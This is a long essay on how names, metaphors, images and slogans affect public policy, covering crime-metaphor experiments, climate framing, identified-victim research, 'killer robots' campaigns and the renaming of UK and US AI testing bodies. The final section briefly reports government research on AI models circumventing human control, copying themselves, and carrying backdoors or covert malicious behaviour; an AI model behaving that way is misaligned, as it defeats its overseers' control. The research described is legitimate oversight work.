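Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, made the best-known claim that a single word can change the remedy people propose. They gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city, Addison, and asked what the city should do. The crime figures were the same in every report, but half the students read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" Addison and "lurking" in its neighbourhoods, while the other half read that it was a "virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" its neighbourhoods. Two coders who did not know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police and longer sentences, and social reform, such as better schools and less poverty.

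Among people who read a report describing crime as a beast, 74% chose enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read one describing it as a virus. When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, only 3% named the metaphor, while most named the statistics.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky's second experiment changed one word in a report about crime, calling it either "a beast" or "a virus" ravaging the city. Among 253 people, 71% of those who read "beast" favored enforcement, compared with 54% of those who read "virus". The difference disappeared (64% against 65%) when people first wrote down a synonym for one of the two words and then read a report that contained neither. In a related experiment, people chose what to investigate about the crime problem, and the metaphor's effect disappeared when it was moved from the first sentence of the report to the last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky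 conclude that an early metaphor affects how people interpret the facts that follow.

This is an attractive result for anyone looking for a better name. But Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, found three weaknesses in the design:

1. The original experiments had no neutral version, so nobody could tell whether the beast pushed people towards enforcement or the virus pushed them away from it.
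2. The rest of the text was full of further metaphors. The city's "defense systems" had weakened and it had "succumbed", words that suit a beast and a virus equally well, so the famous single word had a good deal of help.
3. Nobody had asked people what they thought about crime policy before they read the text.

Steen and colleagues added a version that simply called crime a "problem", and wrote another text without the supporting metaphors. They ran the experiment once in the Netherlands and three times in the United States, asking people to rank five measures. The metaphor made no difference in any of the four experiments. The last had 1,026 participants, enough for a good chance of detecting even a small effect. In that experiment, people's top two choices included an average of 1.05 enforcement measures when crime was a beast, 1.09 when it was a virus and 1.10 when it was simply a problem.

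People in the experiments favored tougher measures after reading about crime, whichever version they read. The average score rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Dutch experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the first American one. Talking about crime may therefore be enough to increase support for a city's police.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied with two new experiments and three studies of how people currently thought about crime. They argue that opinion had shifted since their first work, so researchers need up-to-date measures of it, and they report that the metaphors still had an effect. The first point is reasonable, because neighbourhood watch, which counted as an enforcement measure on the list that Steen's team used, could easily strike people as community work. But the reply also makes the finding less useful. If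 an effect appears only when researchers have adjusted the options to current opinion, it's unlikely to appear in a council meeting.

The two sides also asked somewhat different questions. The gap of 17 or 18 points came from people who had to think of a solution unaided, while Steen's participants saw all five measures. A metaphor may affect what comes to mind first and lose most of its influence once people see the alternatives. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had tested something like this in 2011, and still found that 40% of the beast group and 22% of the virus group chose to look into the police or prisons from a list of four topics. But that experiment had only 178 people, and the larger ones that followed deserve more weight.

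People can see that the two metaphors for crime suggest different remedies. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, a 2013 follow-up study, people read both metaphors side by side and matched each with a crime programme, and 87% of the choices for the beast were enforcement. It is much less certain whether people follow a metaphor's implication when they have their own views about crime.

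### The same policy under another name

Experiments on carbon pricing measure a more practical outcome, whether people will accept a higher price. In 2010 David Hardisty, Eric Johnson and Elke Weber asked 898 Americans to choose between otherwise identical products, one of which cost more because of a surcharge for its carbon emissions. Some people read that the surcharge was a tax and others that it was an offset. Republicans and independents were more willing to pay it when it was called an offset, while the label made no difference to Democrats. The researchers argue that the label changes the order in which people think of arguments, so that a Republican who reads "tax" starts with the objections.

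But when another American survey described the costs of a climate law as "higher taxes" to some people and "higher prices" to others, the word "taxes" did not reduce support. The results may differ because "tax" was compared with a different alternative. An offset sounds like a purchase that does some good, while higher prices are no more welcome than higher taxes. An offset is also ordinarily a different thing from a tax, so some people may have been responding to what they thought they were buying.

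Researchers have also compared mitigation and adaptation, the two approaches to climate change that divided flood policy in Virginia and the Netherlands. Wolters and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who were already very concerned responded better to texts about mitigation, and people with little concern to texts about adaptation. Stolle's preference for "recurrent flooding" fits this quite well. In another experiment in their review, a text about "resilience" made people more cautious and less confident that they could prepare, whereas one about "adaptation" lowered their concern but encouraged them to prepare for themselves. Officials who consider "coastal resilience" a harmless substitute may therefore be mistaken.

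The largest recent test of a whole justification for a policy is *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions* (Lindahl, Engström and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 12,325 adults in Germany, Spain, France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. One introduction mentioned Russia's invasion of Ukraine, energy shortages and the need to secure supplies. The other mentioned floods, droughts, food shortages and the need to avoid further climate damage. Everyone then rated the same three European Union proposals from 1 to 7: raising renewable energy to about 45% of supply, improving energy efficiency, and setting a minimum tax on energy for heating and transport.

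Lindahl and colleagues had predicted that the energy security introduction would win more support. Support averaged 4.79 with that introduction and 4.76 with the climate one, a difference well within what chance would produce. But people reacted in opposite ways depending on which recent crisis they said had most changed how they saw their future. The climate introduction raised support by 0.24 points among those who named the climate, and lowered it by 0.17 among those who named immigration and by 0.32 among those who named the financial crisis. Support did not clearly change among those who named the pandemic or the energy crisis.

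The paper also emphasizes a much larger difference. Among people who read the climate introduction, those most worried about the climate averaged 5.56 and everyone else 4.53. Most of that one-point gap would exist under any wording, because people who worry about climate change favor climate policy. The introduction itself had an effect of a quarter of a point. The two texts also differed in more than a label, since one mentioned a war and the other the price of food.

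People sometimes cite surveys like the one by Choi, Wehde and Maulik, in *Politics of problem definition*, as evidence of a stronger effect. They found that Americans' definitions of climate change were especially good predictors of their support for renewable energy and rules on pollutants, though other factors mattered more for other policies. But because the survey did not assign those definitions at random, people who already favour regulation may well have defined the problem as one that regulation can solve, as the theory that names follow remedies would predict.

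### What an average effect does to a majority

To picture a small shift on the seven-point scale, imagine 10,000 voters with the same mix of worries as the European sample. Suppose that every group is evenly divided over a measure and that opinion within each group follows a bell curve. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers are spread, was about 1.45 points in the survey. Moving a group by a tenth of that, or about 0.15 points, would carry about 4% of its members across the middle.

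The climate group has 2,420 voters. The climate introduction moves them by 0.24 points, or 0.17 of a standard deviation, which converts nearly 7% of them, or about 160 people. The same calculation for the other groups gives:

| Crisis that mattered most | Voters | Change with climate wording, in points | Votes gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 2,420 | +0.24 | +160 |
| Energy | 1,740 | +0.09 | +45 |
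| Pandemic | 1,720 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Immigration | 1,990 | −0.17 | −95 |
| Financial crisis | 2,130 | −0.32 | −185 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **−0.03** | **−75** |

A measure with 5,050 supporters under the energy wording would lose under the climate wording, with 4,975. With 4,800 supporters under the energy wording it would lose under both, and with 5,200 it would pass under both. So the choice of justification could decide a very close referendum, but hardly any other. The 75-vote loss is also only an estimate, and given the survey's margin of error, the climate wording could lose about 200 votes or gain about 50.

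The even split also overstates the case for the climate wording. Most people in the climate group probably supported the measure already, and making supporters more enthusiastic adds no votes. But enthusiasm matters outside a referendum. A party that needs volunteers, or a minister who needs a particular faction, might reasonably accept a net loss of 75 votes in return for stronger backing from the people who matter most to them.

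Many published experiments report larger effects than this. Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized average effects on attitudes, but almost none on behaviour. If a medium effect is four-tenths of a standard deviation and moves everyone in the same direction, a measure that began with 4,200 supporters out of 10,000 would end with nearly 5,800. That would be enough to win a vote, provided the effect lasted until polling day and opponents did not counter it.

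### Opponents and the passage of time

In politics, somebody nearly always offers a counterargument. Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested how competing arguments affect opinion on issues such as whether a city should restrict new building. People who heard only one strong argument, such as the protection of open space, moved towards it. When they also heard a strong argument from the other side, such as the economic cost, their opinions ended up close to those of people who had heard neither. A strong argument usually outweighed a weak one, however often people heard the weak one. Amsalem and Zoizner likewise found that competition between frames greatly reduced their effect on attitudes.

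Competing frames do not always cancel out, because one may be more persuasive than the other. Wolters and colleagues review an experiment by McCright and others that presented climate policy in terms of the economy, national security, public health or Christian stewardship, each with or without a message denying climate change. The four positive frames did little. The denial message clearly reduced belief in climate change and support for climate policy, and it appealed especially to conservatives. An advocate who chose one of the four frames by testing them without an opposing message would be choosing among frames that have little effect.

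The effects also fade with time. In later experiments, Chong and Druckman gave people opposing messages some time apart. Many people followed whichever message they had heard most recently, because the effect of the first had faded. Those who formed a firm opinion when they heard the first message were more likely to stick to it. In the imaginary referendum, a campaign that started with 4,200 supporters and lost half its gain before polling day would finish with about 4,990, just short of a majority. The campaign could repeat its message, but the other side could do the same.

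This makes one-off experiments a poor guide to a name that officials use for decades. They may overstate its influence, since people take the survey without hearing any objections. They may also understate it, since no survey experiment reproduces years of required use. The paperwork law put the word "burden" on forms and into budgets, so officials in Washington had to keep using it whether or not it persuaded them.

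Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath doubt that new justifications can do much to increase public support for climate policy. In two experiments with a total of 1,675 people, they replaced the usual argument about climate risks with arguments about green jobs and innovation, stronger communities or better health. None of these reliably increased support. Lindahl and colleagues nevertheless cite their paper, *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, as an example of how such benefits might broaden support.

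Other researchers have had more success presenting climate change in terms of health. Wolters and colleagues count this among the most consistently effective approaches, sometimes even with people hostile to the subject, though they also mention the failure in McCright's experiment. The results probably differ partly because researchers compare different things. A text that describes a health benefit people had not considered gives them a new reason to support a policy, so it should have more effect than a new label for reasons they already know. That effect will shrink once most people have heard about the benefit.

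The results on climate are probably weak because most people have been hearing about it for decades and know which side they are on. If so, a name could have more effect on a newer problem, since Guber and Bosso argue that frames work best on unfamiliar issues. But in the experiment by Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, people tended to respond less to terms they did not know. Someone who invents a new name may therefore have to make it familiar first, and opponents would have the same time to get people used to theirs.

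## Evidence on images, victims and slogans

Most survey experiments test a name on its own, but campaigners usually pair it with a photograph or a victim's story. People who recommend this expect it to help in three ways. A vivid image is easier to recall than a table of figures, so the problem should come to mind more often. One identified person should move people more than a statistic does. And a short phrase should let a coalition campaign together before its members agree on exactly what they want. The claim about identified victims is the best known of the three, but it has done badly in recent tests.

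### Images and memory

The classic demonstration that memorable cases distort judgement used lists of names. In 1973 Tversky and Kahneman read out lists of 39 names, each with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. One group of listeners tried to recall the names, and on average remembered 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the rest. Another 99 people judged whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Tversky and Kahneman used the term "availability" for this shortcut of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

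In 1982 Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments on whether vivid information is more persuasive than dull information, and found that most showed no advantage. One likely reason is that people in an experiment have to read whatever the researcher hands them, while a newspaper reader can turn the page. If so, a good picture helps mainly by getting people to look. That fits what happened with the ozone hole, when NASA's maps got coverage that a British graph of the same ozone loss had not.

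### One girl or three million children

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reports the best-known experiments on identified victims. The researchers paid people five one-dollar bills for filling in an unrelated survey, then handed them a charity appeal and an envelope. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and saw her photograph. Others read statistics about hunger in Africa, including food shortages that affected more than three million children in Malawi. On average, people gave $2.38 after reading about Rokia, $1.14 after reading the statistics and $1.43 after receiving both, so the statistics seemed to weaken their sympathy for Rokia.

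The researchers also told some people about this inconsistency before they donated. Those people gave less to the identified child and no more to the statistical victims, so total giving fell. Small and colleagues concluded that when people deliberate, they discount their sympathy for an individual but don't gain any for a large number of victims. If that is right, one victim's story should do little to persuade officials, since their job requires them to deliberate.

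Later work makes the original gap look much too large. In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results on the effect of identifying a victim and found an average correlation of 0.05, so it accounted for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in people's responses. The effect was larger when the victim was a single child, shown in a photograph, who was poor through no fault of their own.

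Maximilian Maier and colleagues then repeated the 2007 work as a registered replication, fixing their method and analysis before collecting the data. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists it as a failed replication. The estimated effect was zero, and the upper end of the margin of error was 0.3% of the variation. Another team recruited 2,003 Americans to repeat a related 2005 experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, and found no difference in willingness to contribute between a single identified victim and a single unidentified one.

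The meta-analysis and the failed replication disagree less than they appear to, because the meta-analysis's figure of a quarter of one percent lies within the replication's margin of error. Both are compatible with a tiny effect, but not with one that doubles the size of a gift. The effect may be stronger when people hold real dollar bills than when they answer an online survey. But the Rokia experiment is not a good enough reason to choose a single victim for a campaign.

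### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

Outside the laboratory, one identified child did prompt people to donate a great deal of money. In early September 2015 a three-year-old Syrian boy, Alan Kurdi, drowned with his mother and brother when a smuggler's boat capsized off Turkey. Photographs of his body lying face down on a beach reached more than 20 million people on social media and appeared on front pages around the world. By then the Syrian war had killed at least 250,000 people in over four years, and monitoring groups had published the rising toll throughout.

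Paul Slovic, one of the researchers behind the Rokia experiments, and his colleagues used internet searches and donations to measure the response to the photograph. Before it appeared, searches for "Syria" and "refugees" ran at about a tenth of their September peak, and nobody was searching for "Aylan", the spelling newspapers used. By the end of September, according to Pacific Standard's *A War, a Boy on a Beach*, searches for "Syria" and "refugees" had fallen substantially and there were hardly any for the boy. Interest in the war and the refugees stayed above its August level.

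The Swedish Red Cross had opened a fund for Syrian refugees on 4 August, almost a month before, which gave the researchers a baseline:

| Period | Average given per day, in kronor | Multiple of the week before |
|---|---|---|
| Week before the photograph | 34,284 | 1 |
| First week after | 1,908,437 | 56 |
| Second week after | 404,626 | 12 |
| Sixth week after | 57,990 | 1.7 |

The number of donations rose more than a hundredfold in the first week, so the average gift must have shrunk by almost half, as expected when many new donors give small amounts. The number of donations returned to normal after five weeks and the daily sum after six, although Sweden was still receiving large numbers of asylum seekers. The sixth-week figure was above the baseline by no more than chance could explain.

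Some of the response outlasted the feeling that prompted it. The number of people signing up for monthly donations rose from 106 in August to 1,061 in September. The researchers report that 0.02% of them had cancelled by January, but that would be a fifth of one donor, so the figure is presumably a slip for 2%.

These figures don't show that the identified-victim effect is real, because Slovic's team had no comparison group. In early September, columns of refugees were also walking across Hungary and Germany let them in, and either event could have prompted donations. Journalists soon began to cover the picture's spread, which gave people another reason to look at it. Millions of people also saw it within a few days, while their friends were discussing it and newspapers were covering it, whereas people in an experiment read about Rokia on their own.

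Policy changed in some countries, but not always in the same direction. On the day the photographs appeared, the British prime minister, David Cameron, said that taking more and more refugees was not the answer. Five days later he promised to resettle up to 20,000 Syrians over five years. Public pressure after the photographs is the obvious explanation, and the timing makes it more convincing than most claims that an image changed policy. Germany had already stopped sending Syrians back to other European countries in August, before the photographs appeared. Sweden, whose citizens had given generously, introduced border controls in November and then reduced asylum rights to the minimum that European law allowed.

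By May 2016, boat disasters had killed another 2,510 people that year, and other moving photographs of refugee children had made little difference. Alan's father said that his son had "died for nothing". In June, 51 American State Department officials urged the Obama administration to use military force in Syria, but it continued to resist. Slovic and his colleagues partly blame the lack of convincing options once the public's sympathy was aroused. People moved by the picture could easily give to the Red Cross, but they had no agreed way of ending the war.

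### Disasters and remedies already drafted

The political scientist Thomas Birkland found much the same in American disasters. He studied focusing events by comparing how Congress and interest groups reacted to oil spills, nuclear accidents, earthquakes and hurricanes. Such events can bring new groups into a debate and strengthen those already in it, but the effects depend on which groups are organised around the issue and what kind of harm people can see.

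In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Television viewers saw oil-soaked otters and seabirds, and environmental groups had a visible harm, an obvious culprit and a set of demands. Congress had argued for about 14 years over who should pay for oil spills, largely because members disagreed on whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. In 1986 it had created a clean-up fund without authorising anybody to spend from it. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months after the spill, though most of its main measures had been under discussion before the accident. It allowed spending from the clean-up fund, raised the limits on what shipowners would have to pay, left state laws in force and required double hulls on new tankers.

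The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 frightened far more people than the oil spill did, but Congress passed no comparable law. The accident released little radiation and left no injured people or dead animals to photograph. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power were also already well organised. Opponents said the accident proved that reactors were dangerous, while the industry could reply that the containment building had held. Regulators tightened operator training and emergency planning, which they could do without either side winning the argument.

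Natural disasters provide a cleaner comparison because no company causes them. Earthquake scientists and engineers had a programme of research and building standards to promote after each earthquake. Hurricanes had no equivalent group, and after a storm Congress talked mostly about relief, which survivors need but which does little to protect them from the next storm.

Birkland had only a handful of large accidents to compare, and oil spills differ from reactor accidents in many ways besides the state of the lobbies. He can't tell from this evidence how much the organised groups mattered and how much the otters did. Still, Congress probably couldn't have passed such a detailed law within 17 months unless somebody had already drafted much of it. That fits the garbage can model, in which people hold on to a solution until a suitable problem arises. People who hope a disaster will win support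 for their policy would therefore benefit from drafting the bill beforehand.

### Phrases that rivals can share

A slogan can hold a coalition together because it leaves out the details. Trade unionists, bishops and engineers may all support the same three-word slogan while wanting different laws. But the lack of detail also means their opponents can adopt it.

The term "climate emergency" became a hundred times more common in the year after a UN report of October 2018 on limiting warming to 1.5°C, and Oxford's dictionary makers chose it as their word of the year for 2019. The British Parliament declared a climate emergency after large protests in April 2019. In *'Climate Emergency'*, Wight (2020) examined 18 prominent British policy documents to see who used the language of emergency and why. Campaign groups and opposition parties used it openly to push for emissions cuts. Government departments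 and the governing Conservatives were more inclined to reject it, and when they did borrow methods associated with emergencies, they used them for adaptation and resilience.

So agreeing on a name did not resolve the old dispute between mitigation and adaptation. Parliament's declaration did come shortly before a stronger climate law, the target of net-zero emissions that Britain adopted in June 2019. But ministers had asked their official advisers for a recommendation on that target in October 2018, before the phrase became popular. The protests therefore can't have been the reason for the request, though they may have made the advice easier to accept.

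### "Killer robots"

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have used a catchphrase for more than a decade. Diplomats call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems", roughly meaning weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. In 2013, a coalition of non-governmental organisations seeking a ban launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Critics quickly accused it of scaremongering. In *Forbes*, the lawyer Gregory McNeal complained that the phrase "killer robots" simplified a complex legal and technical question by frightening people.

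The political scientist Charli Carpenter pointed out that this criticism rests on a testable assumption, that people fear the weapons more when they are called "killer robots". She tested it that year in a survey of 1,000 Americans, asking half about "autonomous weapons" and half about "killer robots". A separate question compared weapons that act autonomously with "lethal robots", which sounds more like a soldier than a piece of equipment. Carpenter reported in Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, that neither change of wording made a difference beyond the survey's margin of error. Most people opposed the weapons under either name, nearly 40% of them strongly.

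Kevin Young and Carpenter returned to the subject in a 2018 journal article, which they summarise in Good Authority, to test whether science fiction was behind the public's fears. Their sample of 1,000 Americans said which of a list of popular films and television series they had seen, several featuring murderous machines. Half answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons, to bring the films to mind, and half afterwards. Across the whole sample, the phrase "killer robots" again had no significant effect, and neither did the reminder of science fiction. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more so if they had just answered the film questions, but this applied only to the most devoted fans.

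There are reasons for caution about these results:

- Carpenter's test and the 2018 study may well use the same survey, so they shouldn't count as two independent tests.
- With 500 people in each group, the survey could easily have missed a difference of five or six points.
- Nobody assigned people to watch science fiction, and those who seek it out may differ from others in ways that also affect their views on weapons.
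- Stock photographs, memes and jokes carry images of the Terminator to people who have never seen the films. If everyone already has the picture in mind, one more mention will add little.

This evidence gives McNeal's argument little support, because the argument requires a large effect and a survey of this size would probably have found one. People who explained their opposition in their own words raised moral and tactical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill, and few mentioned science fiction.

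Arguments about what the weapons are for seem to affect public support more than the name does. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, replied to Carpenter in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that support rises when people hear that the weapons are necessary. Governments that want these weapons can make that argument without disputing the name. Unfortunately, none of these surveys seems to have asked whom people would blame for a wrongful killing. The word "robot" could plausibly lead people to blame the machine, and "weapon" the commander who used it.

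Carpenter's conversations with campaigners suggested to her that the "killer robots" label had always been meant more to engage the media than to frighten the public, and she thought it had worked. It was still working in November 2026, thirteen years after the campaign began, when both the Associated Press and AFP covered the latest treaty talks under headlines about "killer robots". The headlines are good evidence that the trope has lasted, but we can't tell from them how much coverage the talks would have received under their official name.

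### Where the treaty talks stand

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 its expert group adopted the final report on three years of work by consensus, according to a UN transcript. Ahead of the convention's review conference in November, the campaign Stop Killer Robots asked governments for a mandate to negotiate a legal instrument (*Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, 2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed one. Halfway through the conference, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

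Instead, early on 21 November the convention's 128 parties agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) quotes the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference as saying that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and had settled on "elaborate". Whether the instrument should be binding remains open, and the expert group may make a recommendation on this, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the campaign called it a "watered-down mandate". The word "elaborate" worked like a coalition's slogan, because every government could agree to it while expecting something different.

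The main obstacles to a treaty on autonomous weapons are the interests of a few powerful states and the convention's rules. The United States and Russia have the technology and do not want a treaty to restrict it. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that any single country can block a decision. In the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, 163 states supported a resolution in October calling for negotiations. Campaigners against landmines faced the same consensus rule in the 1990s, and friendly governments concluded a ban outside the convention in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. Advocates of a treaty on autonomous weapons could also work outside the convention, but the same countries would probably not join.

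"Killer robots" is therefore like "nuclear winter". Both phrases are widely known, but the governments that would have to give something up have not done so. "Killer robots" has probably helped keep the subject in the news. There is no sign that it changed the views of the military powers or of the public, most of whom already disliked the weapons.

### What vividness costs

People who rely on vivid cases also tend to misjudge which dangers are largest. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein, Slovic and others asked Americans to compare causes of death. Respondents thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which at the time killed about twenty times as many. Oil spills show a similar pattern. The *ABT Summer* lost about 260,000 tonnes of oil off Angola in 1991, seven times as much as the *Exxon Valdez*, yet hardly anybody has heard of it. It sank far out at sea and did much less damage to any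 coast, however, so the *Exxon Valdez* was arguably the more important spill. But a danger that leaves nothing to photograph, such as a gradual loss of control over some institution, is likely to be underestimated, as asthma was.

A second worry is that frightening images make people give up. In Kingdon's terms, a problem would turn back into a condition. The evidence on this is mixed, and depends a good deal on whether the audience can do anything:

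| Research | Finding | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen, 2000 | Frightening health messages change behaviour most when people feel able to respond; otherwise people become defensive | Mostly concerns personal risks |
| O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009 | Frightening climate images attract attention but rarely lead to real personal engagement | Small studies |
| Feinberg and Willer, 2011 | Dire climate messages made people who believe that the world is just more sceptical | Small samples |
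| Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015 | Across 127 papers, appeals to fear generally worked and seldom backfired | Few concern government policy |
| Mayer and Smith, 2019 | People who think climate change is unstoppable are less willing to act on it | A correlation only |

The review by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, the largest body of evidence here, goes against the common advice never to frighten people. But its findings may not apply to climate change, because no reader can stop the sea from rising in the way that a smoker shown a picture of a diseased lung can stop smoking. In *Framing the climate crisis*, Merry and Mattingly looked for fatalism in public debate rather than in individuals, using software to analyse how journalists and environmental groups responded to UN climate reports between 2013 and 2022. The tone and content of the responses changed little as the science became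 grimmer. This is evidence against the idea that what these groups publish has become increasingly doom-laden, but it can't show how much dread readers felt or whether it discouraged them.

A vivid case can produce a remedy that addresses the image more than the problem. The Oil Pollution Act banned from Prince William Sound any tanker that had spilled more than a million gallons since 22 March 1989, two days before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there. The ship's owner renamed it and used it elsewhere. But a remedy prompted by an image can also address the problem. Double hulls were an equally direct response to a torn ship, and a Coast Guard study estimated that a double hull would have reduced the spill by 25% to 60%.

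The campaign against killer robots faces a more serious version of this difficulty. Its name suggests a machine that kills on its own, and a treaty written to match would cover weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Yet the campaign's paper for the 2026 conference also refers to reports linking military AI more broadly to serious harm to civilians in Gaza and Iran. Software that recommends targets for an officer to approve is not obviously a robot, and it doesn't fire anything. A government could accept a strict ban on killer robots and still use this software, even if the officer spent only a few seconds on each target.

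## Official records of what AI risks and incidents are called

Governments have renamed several of their AI bodies since 2023, and they publish enough remits, letters and organisation charts for outsiders to check what else changed each time. The dates help show whether a new name led to a change in the work or only reflected a decision already made.

### Safety becomes security in London

Britain's AI testing body has had four names. It began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, then became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, the AI Safety Institute in November, and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired it under all four names.

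"Safety" and "security" suggest different culprits. People mostly use "safety" for harm that a product causes by itself or through its makers' carelessness, and "security" for harm that hostile people cause deliberately. In Stone's terms, "safety" leads to an inadvertent story about developers, and "security" to an intentional story about criminals and foreign states. If officials had taken the new name literally, the institute would have stopped studying whether people could lose control of AI, since that could happen without anyone hostile being involved.

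It went on studying it. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers gave the institute four areas to test, and its later documents show where each topic went:

| Topic | As the Safety Institute, 2023 | As the Security Institute, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons and cyber-attacks** | Part of the first area, "dual-use capabilities" | The first examples ministers give |
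| **Other crime** | Mostly cybercrime | A new team working with the Home Office |
| **Loss of control** | An area of its own | Kept, as "autonomous systems" |
| **Manipulation of people** | Part of "societal impacts" | Kept, as "human influence" |
| **Bias and discrimination** | Part of "societal impacts" | Left to other programmes |

The fourth area in 2023 was the safety and security of the AI systems themselves, and ministers already said then that both were in scope. In the launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised to explore everything from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely, and only bias was clearly dropped from the list later.

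Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the press release for his speech, ruled out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech". It also quoted Kyle's promise that the institute's work "won't change". Both statements can be true only if bias had never taken up much of the institute's time. Freedom of speech wasn't among the four areas in 2023, so ministers were partly ruling out work the institute had never been assigned. They may have had an American audience in mind, though neither document confirms this.

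Press accounts made the change look bigger than it was, much as they had with Virginia's flood study. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute had explicitly given up work on disinformation as well as bias. The press release doesn't mention disinformation, and the institute still studies how AI could deceive and manipulate people.

Ten days after the speech, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias through its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways to reduce discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance. Once ministers had defined the institute's subject as "the most serious risks", responsibility for bias moved to these programmes. Kyle also warned that in future the danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. He included loss of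 control under "security" by describing it as a future security risk.

Researchers at the AI Security Institute use the new name just as loosely. According to the institute's *Our Research Agenda*, one team investigates whether models would try to "permanently circumvent human control" and has built 50 tasks to test whether a system could copy itself without help. The institute now lists alignment, control and autonomy as separate research topics, so it describes its work on loss of control in more detail than it did at its launch as the AI Safety Institute.

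In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute* (2025), the AI Now Institute criticised the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of AI, which carry security risks of their own. It is unclear from the record whether the partnership was new. According to the press release, the UK institute "will" partner with the laboratory, but according to Kyle's letter, it will "continue" to work with partners across government and already collaborates closely with the laboratory.

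The same press release included a deal with the AI developer Anthropic to use its technology for economic growth and public services. The deal would have looked odd if the institute's focus were unsafe products, because Anthropic makes some of the products the institute tests. If the danger is a criminal or a hostile state, government and developer are on the same side. The institute has continued to test Anthropic's models, but these documents don't show whether the friendlier language softened any of its conclusions.

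In July 2026 the government moved the institute without changing its name. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* describes how the prime minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and sent the institute to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the job of getting civil servants to use AI. A government affairs specialist told SC Magazine UK that this treated AI as "a cross-government concern", but complained that cybersecurity was going to a department whose name and main remit don't include it. The move could give the institute better access to the prime minister, but it also puts the testers alongside officials whose success depends on wider use of AI. Either effect could matter more than the difference between "safety" and "security", and the institute's name reflects neither.

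### Safety disappears in Washington

The American institute lost the word "safety" in stages, and its name was among the last things to change. President Biden's administration had set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025, and by February the institute's supporters feared deep cuts. In March, NIST sent its outside partners a new agreement. The EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’* reports that the agreement removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST expected of partners. It also removed the task of developing tools to label synthetic content and trace the origin of content. NIST instead asked partners to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

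British ministers and American officials used "bias" to mean different things. The ministers told their institute to stop working on discrimination by AI systems, while the officials gave their scientists the new task of reducing what the officials considered a political slant in such systems.

The new name came in June. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and attacked "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The center would nonetheless go on testing for threats to national security:

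| | What Lutnick's statement provides |
|---|---|
| **Parent body** | Still NIST |
| **Agreements with developers** | Still voluntary |
| **Main subjects of testing** | "Demonstrable" risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| **Foreign systems** | Assess rivals' AI for backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior" |
| **Work abroad** | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |

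The word "demonstrable" probably limits the center more than its title does. Nobody can yet demonstrate a permanent loss of human control, so a cautious official could leave it out. The remit does include covert behaviour by an AI system, but attributes it to a foreign adversary. British researchers study the same behaviour as something a model might do without anyone intending it, which makes it a problem for any developer, including American ones.

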